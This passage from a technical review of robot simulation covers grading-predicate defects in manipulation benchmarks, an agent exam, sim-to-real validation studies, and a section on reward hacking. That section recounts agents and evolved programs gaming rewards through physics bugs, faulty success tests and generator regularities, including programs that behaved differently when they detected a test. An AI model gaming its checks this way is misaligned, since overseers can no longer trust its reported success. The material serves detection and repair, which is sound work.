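| Missing condition | The robot should shake a bottle, but lifting it 3 cm is enough |
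| Unstated requirement | The robot should pick up two bottles, but they must also be at the center of the table |
| Proxy signal | The predicate reads the command to open the gripper, so an object still held 21 cm above its stand counts as placed |
| Loose geometry | The region that counts as the target is too large |
| Transient success | A stack of blocks counts while it is toppling |

Benchmark designers often check a predicate by running a scripted expert and confirming that it passes. That leaves half-finished attempts and unusual solutions untested, and learned policies produce both. The audit by Song and colleagues looks for such cases:

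1. A language model writes down what the instruction requires and, separately, what the code accepts.
2. It proposes situations in which the two would disagree.
3. It builds each situation in the unmodified simulator and runs the original predicate.
4. A second model, which never sees the code, judges from rendered images whether the robot completed the task.

The first model proposed 568 situations across 142 tasks, and the predicate gave the predicted verdict in 183 of them. Reviewing the results and removing duplicates left 61 defects across 49 tasks.

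| Benchmark | Phantom successes | Silent failures |
|---|---|---|
| RoboTwin 2.0 | 20 | 11 |
| RoboCasa365 | 17 | 1 |
| RoboDojo | 3 | 9 |

There are probably more defects, since the audit confirmed only ones it checked for. It also relies on a model to judge images. Li and colleagues report that the best of 13 such models reached a balanced accuracy of only 0.77 on a separate test of judging robot manipulation, where guessing would score 0.5.

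Song and colleagues then repaired the predicates. The new versions measure contact forces instead of gripper commands, match their conditions to the instruction, and require success to last for one second. The repaired predicates still accepted 1,233 expert runs. The old and new versions gave different results on up to 9.1% of a released policy's rollouts. An error of that size could hide or create the ten-point difference that takes 356 rollouts per agent to detect.

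### The Embodied First Exam

*Embodied First Exam* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests coding agents on frozen scenes and includes several checks on its grading predicates. A robot that does nothing must fail every task, and a reference solution must pass wherever one exists. Before adding a group of tasks, the researchers also told an agent to pass them without solving them, and they fixed the grading if it succeeded. The exam has 1,156 tasks for 47 simulated robots, but 392 have no reference solution, so some of those may be unsolvable.

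Each agent chooses how to control the robot. It can send commands one at a time, write a program, or train a policy. A task can have up to three settings, all with the same starting scene and success rule:

- In the *Privileged* setting, the agent can read the exact state of the simulator and reset it without limit. It usually submits a recorded sequence of actions, which a separate program replays.
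- In the *Standard* setting, the agent gets only what the robot's sensors would provide, and usually no resets. The simulation pauses while the agent thinks.
- The *Realtime* setting is the same, but the simulation keeps running.

Wang and colleagues report results on a core set of 456 hard tasks, some of which lack one or more settings. The table shows the four best of the eight agents they tested.

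| Model | Standard, 456 tasks | Privileged, 391 tasks | Realtime, 54 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 33.6% | 77.5% | 31.5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 25.0% | 59.3% | 7.4% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 24.1% | 42.7% | 9.3% |
| Kimi 3.1 Pro | 10.1% | 37.6% | 7.4% |

On the 391 tasks with both settings, GPT-6 Astra solved 77% with privileged access and 30% with standard access. It solved 191 tasks only with privileged access and four only with standard access.

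#### What resets and exact state contribute

To explain the drop, Wang and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra parts of the privileged access on the same 391 tasks:

| Access | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Sensors only | 28% |
| Exact state of every object | 45% |
| Unlimited resets and saved states | 53% |
| Both | 68% |
| Full Privileged setting | 77% |

The first row is slightly lower than the 30% reported above because 50 of the tasks ran in real time here. Resets helped more than exact state. Of the successes with resets, only 14% came in the first episode and 66% in an episode that started from a saved state, so the agent mostly solved tasks by retrying the hard part.

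With unlimited resets, an agent can practice on a new scene until something works. A recorded sequence of actions that solves one fixed scene might fail if an object started 2 cm to the left. Privileged success therefore shows that the agent can find a solution, while Standard success is better evidence that it can handle a scene it hasn't practiced on.

How much each kind of access helped depended on the type of step at which the agent had failed. Runs with exact state solved 21% of 91 failures at steps that need precision, such as a tight fit or catching a ball, and runs with resets solved 36%. Control runs that only hid the message announcing success solved 19%, so exact state helped little at these steps. Exact state solved 34% of 97 failures at coarser steps, such as putting an object in a container, compared with 14% for the control runs.

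The control run also shows that results vary between attempts, since with no extra help the agent solved some tasks it had just failed. Every agent made only one attempt per task in each setting, so small differences between agents mean little. Repeating the attempts is expensive, because a Standard attempt by GPT-6 Astra cost $27 on average at list prices, and 100 attempts at each core task would cost about $1.2 million.

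The scores also depend on the software that connects the model to its tools. GPT-6 Astra solved 34% of the Standard tasks in OpenAI's Codex but 22% in Anthropic's Claude Code. The core set also leaves out tasks that GPT-6 Luna, a model from the same family, had already solved, which may put GPT-6 Astra at a disadvantage.

#### Tasks with hidden dynamics

One group of 30 tasks, RoboEngineer, tests whether an agent can adapt to unfamiliar physics. The agent tunes a controller for a drone, car, humanoid or four-legged robot in a simulator it can access. It then tries the controller in a second simulator, whose dynamics differ in undisclosed ways, and uses the results to improve the controller. The final score comes from episodes the agent hasn't seen. In the block task, the agent would practice on a table with μ = 0.4, make a few trial pushes on a table with unknown friction, and then be scored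 on that second table from new starting positions.

This design combines new physics with new episodes, so the agent can't pass by finding a single sequence of actions that works. Fifteen of the tasks are in the core set and count toward the Standard scores. But RoboEngineer has no Privileged version, so the comparison of 77% with 30% doesn't cover adaptation to hidden dynamics.

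## How agents exploit errors in the simulator

A policy can pass every test on new scenarios and still depend on a fault in the physics engine, because the test scenarios run on the same engine. Aljalbout and colleagues warn that a policy can score very well just by exploiting the modeling errors and corner cases of one simulator. Researchers call this *reward hacking*, meaning that the agent earns the reward in a way the designer didn't intend.

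### Why training finds rare faults

The learning algorithm reinforces any action that earns reward, whether or not the physics behind it is realistic. Training also runs an engine for far longer than any developer watches it. Suppose a fault in the engine makes one kind of collision throw a body forward once in every million steps. A developer who watches 300 rollouts of 256 steps has only a 7% chance of seeing it. In the Kinetix training described earlier, with 524,288 steps per round, it would happen about every second round. If the throw earns a high reward, each occurrence makes the actions that led to it more likely, until the agent relies on the fault.

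Agents exploit flaws in the success test and in the scenario generator too, and each kind of flaw needs a different repair.

| What the agent relies on | Documented case | What needs repair |
|---|---|---|
| False physics | Simulated robots bounced along on the force that pushed them out of the ground | The engine, its settings or the permitted actions |
| A faulty success test | A robot hand moved between the camera and an object, so it appeared to hold the object | The success predicate or the reward |
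| A regularity of the generator | Food and poison always alternated, so agents could ignore what they saw | The sampling rules |

*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 accounts of surprising AI behavior, both useful and unwanted. It divides reward hacking into two categories, flawed rewards and weak environments, and calls the boundary between them fuzzy.

### Free energy from integration and collisions

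In 1994 Karl Sims evolved virtual creatures made of jointed blocks. According to *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), an earlier collection of cases, some of the swimmers reached impossible speeds by quickly twitching small body parts. The engine used a simple Euler method, whose errors build up during fast motion. The simplest version, which updates positions with the old velocity, shows how twitching can pay. For a part that swings back and forth like a weight on a spring, each step multiplies the energy E:

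$$E_{k+1} = E_k\left(1 + \omega^2 \Delta t^2\right)$$

Here ω is 2π times the number of swings per second. With a step of 1 ms, the energy of a part that swings once per second grows 4% every second. At ten swings per second, it grows about 51-fold every second. The update that uses the new velocity, described in the section on physics engines, avoids this steady growth.

Sims's jumping creatures used a different fault, an error in the collision code that threw them into the air when they knocked the corners of two of their own body parts together in a certain way. After Sims fixed both faults, the creatures evolved ways of moving that obeyed the laws of physics.

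Cheney and colleagues later evolved soft robots in a simulator that chose its time step according to the number of cells in the body. Robots with only a few cells got a large step, and their lowest cells sank into the ground before the engine detected the contact. The engine then pushed the cells out, which made the robots vibrate and drift quickly across the floor. If the ground acts as a spring of stiffness k, pushing a cell out from depth δ releases energy of ½kδ². Normally the cell would have lost that much energy while sinking, but here no force resisted it on the way down, so the robot gained energy. Since δ can be as large as the cell's speed times the time step, doubling the step can quadruple the energy gained.

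Agents can also exploit errors in the simulator's arithmetic. In 1997 Feldt evolved a controller to brake aircraft landing on a carrier, and near-perfect solutions appeared almost at once. They applied forces so large that the number overflowed, and the program sometimes recorded zero. Because the score rewarded low stress on the plane and pilot, forces that would have destroyed both received near-perfect scores.

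### The hide-and-seek agents

The best-known case comes from OpenAI's *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider et al., 2019), which trained two teams of agents to play hide-and-seek in MuJoCo. At each step, hiders earned 1 point if all of them were out of sight and lost 1 if a seeker saw any of them. Seekers received the opposite score. Agents could move, grab objects and lock them in place.

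After about 25 million games, the hiders were building shelters from boxes. About 75 million games later, the seekers were using ramps to climb in, and within another 10 million the hiders had learned to lock the ramps at the edge of the play area. After 380 million games in total, the seekers were climbing a locked ramp onto a box and riding the box to the shelter. The researchers had expected ramp locking to be the last stage.

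This *box surfing* worked because the program moved each agent by applying a force directly to its body, instead of simulating legs that push on the floor. It applied the force even when the agent stood on a box, so an agent that had grabbed the box carried it along. A person standing on a box can't do this, because pushing themselves forward pushes the box backward. The movement rule caused surfing, and a perfect contact solver would have permitted it too, although Dharna and colleagues describe it as a bug in the physics simulator. Hiders did exploit contact errors when they pushed ramps into a corner at just the right angle, which sent the ramps through the wall and out of the seekers' reach.

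The hiders eventually learned to lock every box before building, though teams of one or two often ran out of time. Average statistics gave little sign of the seekers' box surfing. The distance boxes moved during play, which Baker and colleagues recorded, rose only slightly.

### The floating solar panels

The same thing can happen when a language model writes designs, not only when a policy chooses actions. *Optimized Three-Dimensional Photovoltaic Structures with LLM guided Tree Search* (Brenner, Dorfman and Platt, 2026) looked for arrangements of solar panels that collect more energy than a flat panel. A language model repeatedly rewrote a program that generated the panels' shapes. A simulator then traced sunlight onto each design at six-minute intervals through one June day in Boston, and the search built on the designs that collected the most energy.

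The first winners scored about four times as high as a flat panel, but they had tiers floating in midair. Light passed under these tiers and reached the panels below. The designs were possible because the simulator had no gravity, and they didn't depend on any error in the optics. A coding agent spotted the problem and added a check that starts from the panels on the ground, follows shared corners to the others, and heavily penalizes any design with panels it can't reach. The check removes floating tiers but doesn't test strength, so a large tier attached at a single corner could still pass.

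The next winning designs exploited a numerical error. They contained slivers less than a millimeter across and stacks of overlapping panels separated by tiny gaps. At that scale, the simulator's test for whether one panel shades another failed, so light passed through solid panels and was counted more than once. Comparing the total light absorbed with the sunlight that crosses the structure's outline would expose the error, since panels can't absorb more light than reaches them.

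After further fixes, the best design collected 2.3 times as much energy as a flat panel, using up to five times the panel area. That was 2.9% more than a human-designed open cube with the same area limit. The improvement is plausible but small, and it was measured in the patched simulator, which covers a single day and counts only direct sunlight.

### Faulty tests and regular generators

An agent can also get a false success without breaking any physical law. Krcah evolved simulated creatures to jump and first scored them by the greatest height their center of gravity reached. Some evolved into tall towers. Krcah then scored the creatures by how high their initially lowest block rose above the ground. This produced creatures with a heavy head on a long pole. They kicked off and toppled head-first, swinging the foot of the pole into the air, and scored nearly ten times higher than before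 without jumping.

A stronger agent may find a flaw that weaker ones missed. In the dungeon game NetHack, Klissarov and colleagues trained an agent to reach a character called the Oracle, and it succeeded in 40% of attempts, far more than earlier methods. It had learned to eat a monster that causes hallucinations, which make other monsters appear as random characters. When one of them looked like the Oracle, the success test counted it as the Oracle. None of the earlier algorithms tested had found this trick, so finding no exploits with weak agents is poor evidence that a strong agent will find none.

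Agents can exploit the generator instead, as in the food-and-poison case. Ellefsen, Mouret and Clune wanted networks to learn during their lifetime which objects were safe to eat. The program always alternated food and poison, so evolution produced networks that ignored the objects and reversed whatever had happened last. Randomizing the order solved the problem. The shortcut questions for language models described earlier have a similar effect.

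### How to find an exploit

Five checks, roughly in order of effort, cover most of these cases.

1. **Watch rollouts**, starting with the highest scores and any sudden improvement. Foerster and colleagues saw rewards rise steadily as they trained agents to fight battles in StarCraft II. Only when they watched did they see that the agents were leaving the area they controlled, which handed their units to the game's own competent AI.

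2. **Log energy and penetration.** For each step, compute

$$\varepsilon_k = E_{k+1} - E_k - W_k$$

   where E is the total mechanical energy, including any stored in springs or soft contacts, and W is the work done by the motors and any other outside forces. Friction and impacts only remove energy, so if ε adds up to a clearly positive amount over a second or so, the engine is creating energy. The deepest overlap between bodies should also stay small compared with their size. Box surfing would pass both checks, because the program's force on the agent counts as motor work. A momentum check would catch it, since only the floor should be able to change the combined horizontal momentum of the agent and the box.

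3. **Halve the time step and rerun** the same policy on the same seeds, without changing how often the policy acts. In the twitching example, this cuts the energy growth from 51-fold to 7-fold per second. Compare success rates instead of individual paths, because collisions amplify harmless differences. This check can't detect a wrong rule, such as the one behind box surfing.

4. **Run a sim-to-sim test.** If the score collapses in a second engine, the policy probably depends on something specific to the first. That may be an exploit or just a different friction setting, so the failed rollouts need a closer look.

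5. **Replay the behavior with a script.** A short program repeats the suspicious movement without the policy, changing one condition at a time. For the ramps, it could push one into a corner at a hundred angles and count how many pass through the wall. The script isolates the cause, and engineers can run it again after every change to the engine.

### Remedies and the exploits that follow

Fixing the fault is the most direct remedy, but the next search often finds another. William Punch and a group of physicists used an evolutionary algorithm to look for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms. The algorithm placed all the atoms at the same point, which the physicists' energy model didn't forbid. They corrected the model, but the next results broke a different physical law, and the physicists then ended the collaboration. Brenner and colleagues instead treat repair as part of the method.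 They run the search, have the coding agent and a human expert inspect the best-scoring results, patch the code, and run the search again.

A patch can also make the simulator less accurate. Cheney and colleagues stopped their robots from vibrating partly by adding damping wherever a body touched the ground. Damping also slows legitimate walking, so too much would widen the reality gap.

A penalty prevents an exploit only if it is larger than the reward the exploit brings. In early versions of hide-and-seek, the hiders took a wall and kept running away behind it. Baker and colleagues introduced a reward of −10 for going too far outside an 18 m square. A game has 144 scored steps, and the hiders score 2 points more for a step when they are hidden than when they are visible, a difference of up to 288 points per game. A single penalty of 10 points would therefore be too small, but the same penalty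 at every step spent too far outside would make running away a bad choice.

A penalty on extreme actions subtracts an amount such as c‖a‖² from the reward, where a is the action and c sets the strength. This discourages twitching, but it also discourages legitimate fast movements such as jumping. Limiting commands to what the real motor can deliver is often better, and a similar limit on the brakes would probably have prevented the aircraft overflow. Neither measure would stop box surfing, which needs only ordinary forces.

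Noise works best against exploits that need precision. If a ramp passes through a wall only when the angle is within 0.1° of a certain value, random errors of up to 1° in either direction make the exploit fail about nine times in ten. Exploits that tolerate variation survive, as they did in the hide-and-seek game, which already randomized its rooms, boxes and starting positions. With less randomization, the agents in that game reached fewer stages of strategy. A policy can also come to depend on the noise itself, as the jittering Khepera controller did.

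Agents can also exploit an automatic check if it helps decide which of them survive. Ofria studied small self-copying programs and tried to remove any mutant that copied itself faster than its parent, measuring each one in a separate test environment. Programs evolved that stopped copying themselves when they received the test's fixed inputs. When Ofria randomized the inputs, programs evolved that used their faster method only some of the time, so some of them passed the test. Ofria finally solved the problem by tracking copying rates in the main environment. This is a reason to keep at least one check on a robot policy, such as the second engine, out of training and model selection.

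### When a surprising solution is real

Some strange solutions are valid, so banning everything unexpected would discard them. Cully and colleagues used an algorithm to find a six-legged robot's fastest gait for every combination of how often each foot touched the ground. They assumed it couldn't walk with no foot contact, but the simulated robot flipped over and walked on its elbows, which breaks no physical law. Batra and colleagues trained a simulated humanoid without the usual rule against falling, and it slid along on its hips. Whether a real humanoid could do the same depends on the friction and strength of its hips, so this gait needs a hardware test.

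A surprising solution is more likely to be real if someone can explain it using physics from outside the simulator. In 2014 Mario Krenn's program for designing quantum-optics experiments produced a ten-dimensional entangled state, although Krenn had believed that the available equipment could reach only nine dimensions. After several days of discussion, Krenn realized that the program had found a valid way past the supposed limit by rediscovering a technique from the early 1990s, which was new to Krenn. Laboratories have since observed some of the effects that this line of work predicted.

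Success on real hardware is stronger evidence than success in a simulator, but the design should work in more than one place. Bird and Layzell evolved a physical circuit to generate a steady 25 kHz signal. The best circuit scored almost perfectly by acting as a radio receiver and amplifying signals from nearby computers. It would have failed in a room without those computers.

A solution that works on the real machine can still be unacceptable. Dharna and colleagues describe a learned controller that kept the plasma stable in a real fusion reactor by using magnetic coils intended for another purpose. This put so much mechanical strain on the machine that the reactor's engineers asked the researchers not to do it again. The researchers retrained the controller with those coils unavailable, and the new controller kept the plasma stable without the strain.

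## Measuring whether simulated motion matches real motion

Objects in an engine with no exploitable faults can still move differently from real ones. Measuring the difference involves both *verification*, which checks whether the program solves its equations correctly, and *validation*, which checks whether those equations describe the real system well enough for the intended use. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) distinguishes both from *calibration*, which adjusts the model's parameters to fit data.

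A simulation can pass verification but still fail validation. *Ten Steps to Becoming a Musculoskeletal Simulation Expert* (2023) describes a simulated walker that obeys Newton's laws but uses less energy per meter as it speeds up beyond its preferred pace, which contradicts what researchers know about human walking. According to Kurtz and Castro, simulation tools in aerospace and car design have formal procedures for both checks, while most robotics engines use methods from graphics and games that favor speed over accuracy.

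### Checking an engine against exact answers

Verification needs no robot, because some simple motions have exact solutions. Abderezaei, Nechyporenko and colleagues (2026), in *Physically Accurate Rigid-Body Dynamics in Particle-Based Simulation*, present seven tests of this kind. In one, a box starts from rest on a slope of angle θ and slides a distance

$$x(t) = \tfrac{1}{2}\, g\,(\sin\theta - \mu\cos\theta)\, t^2$$

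A box released from rest on a 30° slope slides 0.75 m in one second if the friction coefficient μ is 0.4, and 1.18 m if it is 0.3. An engine set to μ = 0.4 passes verification if its box slides 0.75 m. If the real slope has a coefficient of 0.3, the simulation is wrong by more than 40 cm even though it calculated the motion correctly for the value it was given.

In another test, a constant force F pushes a box of mass M along level ground:

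$$x(t) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\frac{F}{M} - \mu g\right) t^2$$

The default values are a 17 N push, a 4 kg box and μ = 0.4, so friction cancels all but 1.3 N of the push. A 1% error in the friction force therefore changes the acceleration by about 12% and the position after 10 s by about 2 m. The remaining tests spin a box, repeat the first three motions with an irregular rabbit-shaped model, and push a box with a rod so that it turns as it slides.

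Abderezaei and colleagues compared MuJoCo, a standard position-based method, and their corrected version of that method. Over 10 s, the standard method's position errors in the rabbit tests reached about a million meters. The corrected version and MuJoCo had similar position errors, but the rabbit tumbled in two of the MuJoCo tests. The researchers attribute the tumbling to unstable contact forces on the rabbit's mesh.

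A verification test should also run at least as long as the rollouts that will use the engine, because velocity errors accumulate. When the researchers removed one of their corrections, the pushed box was off by only 0.2 mm after 2 s but by 1.33 m after 10 s. The standard method computes velocity by subtracting two nearly equal positions and dividing by the time step. At 10 m from the origin, 32-bit numbers are spaced about a micrometer apart, so a 1 ms step gives a velocity error of about 1 mm/s.

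*From Prescriptive to Predictive* (2021) calls the *order-of-accuracy test* the most rigorous way to verify code. The tester runs the same problem with several step sizes and checks that the error shrinks at the predicted rate. The sliding-block simulation from the section on physics engines passes, because a step ten times smaller cut the error from 14 mm to 1.4 mm, as expected for a method whose error is proportional to the step.

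### Replaying real actions in the simulator

Validation requires recordings of real motion. To compute one common measure, which Aljalbout and colleagues call *offline replay error*, researchers replay the recorded actions in the simulator and average the squared distance between simulated and recorded states over all time steps. System identification adjusts the simulator's parameters to minimize essentially the same quantity, but validation keeps them fixed. The measure takes little effort because it reuses existing recordings, but it covers only the kinds of motion in those recordings.

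Replay errors usually grow with time because nothing brings the simulation back to the recorded path. On the 30° slope, the distance between a box with μ = 0.4 and one with μ = 0.3 is 0.42t² meters, which is 4 mm after 0.1 s and 42 cm after 1 s. Resetting the simulation to the recorded state every 0.1 s would keep the error to about 4 mm or less. A replay error is therefore hard to interpret without the length of the replay. A large error over a long recording also doesn't rule out successful transfer, since a policy that observes the robot's state may correct small deviations before they grow.

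Collisions can make errors grow much faster. If each bounce multiplies a small difference by ten, a 0.1 mm error in the starting position becomes 1 m after four bounces, and measuring the start ten times more precisely delays this by only one bounce. As with the dish-rack test, the fair comparison is between distributions of outcomes. For example, a real ball dropped 100 times onto a sharp ridge might fall to the left 60 times, and a simulated one 62 times, with starting positions drawn from within the measurement error. If the side depends on differences too small to measure, a simulated drop will match its real counterpart only about 52% of the time. Comparing single paths would therefore make the simulator look hardly better than a coin toss, even though its frequencies are within two percentage points of the real ones.

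### Early tests with real impacts

Before 2021, researchers had rarely compared robotics engines with recordings of fast impacts. *Validating Robotics Simulators on Real-World Impacts* used 550 recorded tosses of a 10 cm acrylic cube onto a wooden table. For each engine, a program searched for the friction, stiffness and damping values that best reproduced the tosses.

| Engine | Best-fitting friction | Average position error | Average rotation error |
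|---|---|---|---|
| Drake | 0.10 | 1.4 cm | 16.5° |
| MuJoCo | 0.22 | 2.5 cm | 21.7° |
| Bullet | 0.36 | 1.5 cm | 16.5° |

Tilting the table until the cube slid gave a friction coefficient of 0.18. Drake and Bullet were about equally accurate, yet Bullet's best-fit friction coefficient was 3.6 times Drake's. A fitted coefficient therefore depends partly on the engine, because it can compensate for simplifications elsewhere in the contact model. The engines reproduced impacts without bounce surprisingly well but generally failed to reproduce bouncing.

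The paper also compared Drake and MuJoCo with 22 recorded landings by Cassie, a two-legged robot. Both simulators captured the robot's overall motion, but the comparison covered only 50 ms around each landing to limit the effect of other errors in the robot model.

### GAUGE

Wang, Feng and colleagues (2026) present a much broader comparison in *GAUGE*. They recorded about 1,560 trials in 22 families of tasks involving rigid objects, rope, cloth and foam, using 16 motion-capture cameras with sub-millimeter accuracy. They also measured material properties separately, such as friction on an inclined plane, cloth stiffness with textile instruments, and foam stiffness by compressing samples.

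They then rebuilt 14 of the task families in Isaac Sim, Genesis and Newton, an engine that uses MuJoCo for rigid bodies. They entered the measured properties and left the other settings at their defaults, so the results show how each engine performs without tuning, not the best it can do.

#### Comparing errors with the spread of real trials

Real trials of the same task differ from one another, so a simulator can't match all of them. Wang and colleagues first average the real trials into one mean path. They then divide the simulator's error by the typical error of a single real trial:

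$$E_{\text{norm}} = \frac{\text{RMSE}\left(g_{\text{sim}},\ \bar{g}_{\text{real}}\right)}{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \text{RMSE}\left(g_{\text{real},i},\ \bar{g}_{\text{real}}\right)}$$

RMSE is the root-mean-square distance between two paths, g is a path, and ḡ is the mean of the N real paths. For rigid bodies, g is the object's position. For cloth, it describes the curvature at markers on the surface, and for foam, the areas of triangles between markers. A score of 1 means the simulation is as far from the mean real path as a typical real trial is.

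The paper's main results use one material per task:

| Task | Isaac Sim | Genesis | Newton |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plastic block falling from a slope | 1.3 | 1.6 | 1.8 |
| Plastic wedge falling into a groove | 1.5 | 10.0 | 6.1 |
| Metal cube sliding down a slope | 0.6 | 0.6 | 2.0 |
| Metal cube on a turntable | 0.2 | 0.6 | 20.0 |
| Bouncing rubber ball | 15.6 | 22.5 | 22.7 |
| Stretching satin | 0.7 | 1.5 | 0.7 |
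| Bending satin | 7.9 | 11.7 | 19.9 |
| Flinging satin | 128.3 | 8.5 | 9.3 |
| Stretching soft foam | 16.2 | 10.1 | 15.5 |
| Shearing soft foam | 26.1 | 15.3 | 26.6 |
| Twisting soft foam | 17.1 | 10.9 | 16.8 |
| Bending soft foam | 10.7 | 14.4 | 10.4 |

No engine is best in every test, and the ranking can change with the material. In the slope task shown in the table, Newton did worst with the metal cube but best with the wooden and plastic ones. In another version of the task, probably one where the cube should stay still, Newton's scores ranged from 6 to 25 while the other engines stayed below 0.1. This is consistent with the slipping that other teams found in MuJoCo.

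A low score can also come from inconsistent real trials. The real satin-stretching trials varied about nine times as much as those with rayon, another fabric. Isaac Sim scored 0.7 on satin and 7.4 on rayon, but multiplying each score by the spread of the real trials gives similar errors of 0.15 and 0.18. The low satin score is therefore mostly due to the variation in the real trials rather than the engine's accuracy.

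#### Cradles, pendulums and foam

In a Newton's cradle, a swinging ball hits a row of hanging balls and the one at the far end flies out. In a real cradle, the last ball received 93% of the first one's momentum, compared with about 19% in the Isaac Sim simulator and 24% in the Newton simulator. A third simulator, Genesis, produced no valid run. Since height grows with the square of speed, the last simulated ball would rise to only 3–6% of the release height, while a real one would rise to 87%. A real ball also hung still for up to 0.38 s between swings, which the simulated balls never did.

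The engines may not be entirely to blame. The benchmark's description of the cradle gives the balls a coefficient of restitution e, the ratio of separation speed to approach speed, of 0.20. In a collision between equal balls, the struck ball receives a fraction (1 + e)/2 of the momentum. With five balls there are four collisions, so if they happen one after another the last ball receives

$$\left(\frac{1+e}{2}\right)^4$$

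The transfer is 13% for e = 0.20, and a transfer of 93% requires e ≈ 0.96. If the engines used 0.20, even an exact solver would have failed the test, so the measured parameter needs checking before anyone blames the contact solvers.

The pendulum was easier. Isaac Sim and Newton made the period about 10% too long, and Genesis made it 2.5 times too long. Even a 10% error puts the simulated pendulum on the opposite side from the real one after five or six swings. Over a longer run without damping, Isaac Sim and Newton lost 3.4% and 2.2% of the energy, while Genesis gained 4.1%.

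Genesis did best in seven of the eight foam tests, including all four with hard foam. In those four, it scored from 1.7 to 10, while the other engines scored from 11 to 58. Isaac Sim and Newton use different methods for foam, yet their scores were within 8% of each other in every foam test. This suggests that some of their error has a common cause, such as how the researchers set up the scene or mapped the material properties.

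### Video models as simulators

Some researchers use a *learned simulator*, a neural network that predicts what happens next instead of solving equations of motion. Many learned simulators are video models. Wang and colleagues tested six video models on five of the rigid-body tasks, giving each a starting image and a written description. They tracked the object in the generated video and used its known size to convert pixels to meters.

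They scored the form of the motion and its physical values separately. An object that starts from rest with constant acceleration covers a distance proportional to t², so its distance plotted against t² should be a straight line. The slope of the line is half the acceleration.

| Quantity | Real value | Closest video model |
|---|---|---|
| Acceleration of a wooden cube on a slope | 2.58 m/s² | 2.06 m/s² |
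| Acceleration of a plastic cube on a slope | 2.57 m/s² | 0.75 m/s² |
| Acceleration of a metal cube on a slope | 2.67 m/s² | 0.43 m/s² |
| Acceleration of a falling ball | 9.81 m/s² | 1.84 m/s² |
| Period of a pendulum | 1.06 s | 1.83 s |

The motion often had roughly the right form but the wrong values. For example, Wan 2.2 and Genie 3 produced pendulums that followed a smooth damped oscillation almost perfectly but had the wrong periods (1.93 and 1.90 s).

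Slow motion explains some of these errors, but no single playback speed can correct them all. Slowing a video by a factor of k divides the apparent acceleration by k² and multiplies a period by k. For Wan 2.7, matching real motion would require playback 7.8 times as fast for the falling ball and 1.7 times as fast for the pendulum.

On the cradle task, six of ten configurations produced no usable sequence, separately counting versions with and without an instruction to avoid impossible physics. That instruction improved results on some tasks and worsened them on others. Scores were better on the turntable task, where several models had zero error, but this test checks only whether the cube's motion would require more force than friction can supply, so a cube that never moves passes.

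### A contact model that worked in only one engine

In *Genie Sim Benchmark*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested whether contact settings fitted in one engine work in another. They recorded a real robot picking up a sponge, replayed its commands in MuJoCo, and searched 120 combinations of contact settings for one that matched the sponge's real path well. They then transferred the resulting settings to MuJoCo Warp and to PhysX, the engine inside Isaac Sim.

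| Engine | Error before fitting | Error after fitting |
|---|---|---|
| MuJoCo | 35.0 mm | 20.8 mm |
| MuJoCo Warp | 59.9 mm | 21.8 mm |
| PhysX | 25.5 mm | 524.6 mm |

With the fitted settings, the robot failed to lift the sponge at all in PhysX, although it had succeeded with the original ones. The fit had roughly halved the friction, from 3.0 to 1.5, and changed two MuJoCo settings that control how contact forces build up, which had no exact equivalent in the transfer. The lift probably failed because PhysX received the lower friction without the softer contact that made that friction work in MuJoCo. Yang and colleagues also suspect the contact model but don't rule out differences in geometry, starting state or numerical method.

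A fitted kettle model transferred much better, cutting the error in PhysX from 38.7 to 26.2 mm. The fit had adjusted the kettle's shape, center of mass and starting angle as well as its contact settings. Shape and center of mass mean the same thing in every engine, which may be why the improvement carried over.

The researchers later made the sponge task work in PhysX by giving the simulated gripper's fingers suitable stiffness and damping. The robot could then lift the sponge with either the original friction value or a newly fitted one. The new fit reduced the overall position error from 41.5 to 26.7 mm but increased the vertical error from 13.4 to 19.4 mm.

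A pen and a shuttlecock had also rolled away in PhysX before the gripper could close. Adding strong rotational damping solved this for both the fitted and unfitted models, so the improvement came from the damping rather than the fitted parameters. With damping added, fitting improved the pen's path by 0.4 pixels, less than the measurement uncertainty of roughly 3 pixels, and made the shuttlecock's path slightly worse.

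### When fitting inflates apparent accuracy

A simulator tuned on a recording will usually match that recording better than new ones. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* therefore requires validation data that calibration hasn't already used. It also describes a framework by Kennedy and O'Hagan that separates wrong parameters from *model discrepancy*, the error that remains even with the best possible parameters. In simplified form,

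$$y_{\text{real}} = f(x;\, \xi^*) + \delta(x) + \varepsilon$$

where f is the simulator with its best parameters ξ\*, δ is the discrepancy in situation x, and ε is measurement error. Fitting can hide part of the discrepancy by distorting the parameters.

Suppose a real slope is 30° with a friction coefficient of 0.3, but an engineer enters 33° in the simulator. Fitting the friction coefficient to a recording of a block sliding down the slope gives 0.36, and the simulation then matches the recording exactly. On a level table of the same material, a block released at 2 m/s slides 0.68 m, but the simulator predicts 0.56 m.

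Yang and colleagues' object study suggests how large this inflation can be. They fitted each object to the earlier part of one recording, then measured the error in both that part and a later one. In MuJoCo, fitting reduced the sponge's error by 41% in the earlier part but only 11% in the later one. For the kettle, the reductions were 37% and 31%. The pen's error fell slightly in the earlier part but rose in the later one, so the researchers rejected that fit. The later parts aren't independent tests, because they come from the same recordings and the researchers inspected them during development.

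Their test of the robot arms is stronger because they replayed a 33-second recording that they had not used to fit either the mechanics or the controller. Typical errors in joint angle ranged from 0.4° to 2.0°. This shows that the fit works on a new motion, though they tested only one such recording.

The cube-toss errors in the 2021 paper come from the best-fitting settings, so they don't show how accurate an engine would be with the measured friction or with another object. New tosses of the same cube would probably give similar errors, because adjusting only three parameters to fit 550 tosses left little room to fit random noise.

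GAUGE largely avoids the problem by measuring material properties separately from the recorded tasks, with one partial exception. Its friction measurement uses a block sliding down an inclined plane:

$$\mu = \frac{g\sin\theta - a}{g\cos\theta}$$

where a is the measured acceleration. The slope task involves nearly the same motion, so a good score there is partly built in. The turntable is a better test of the friction model because the cube moves in a different way.

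Untuned tests, by contrast, can make an engine look less accurate than it could be, since a few adjustments might remove much of its error. A fair evaluation would therefore report the error with measured properties and default settings, then tune the engine on some motions and report the error on different ones. For the sponge, an evaluator could fit the contact settings to several lifts and test them on pushes and drops, repeating the real motions enough times to show how much the outcomes vary.

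## Measuring whether simulated scores predict real performance

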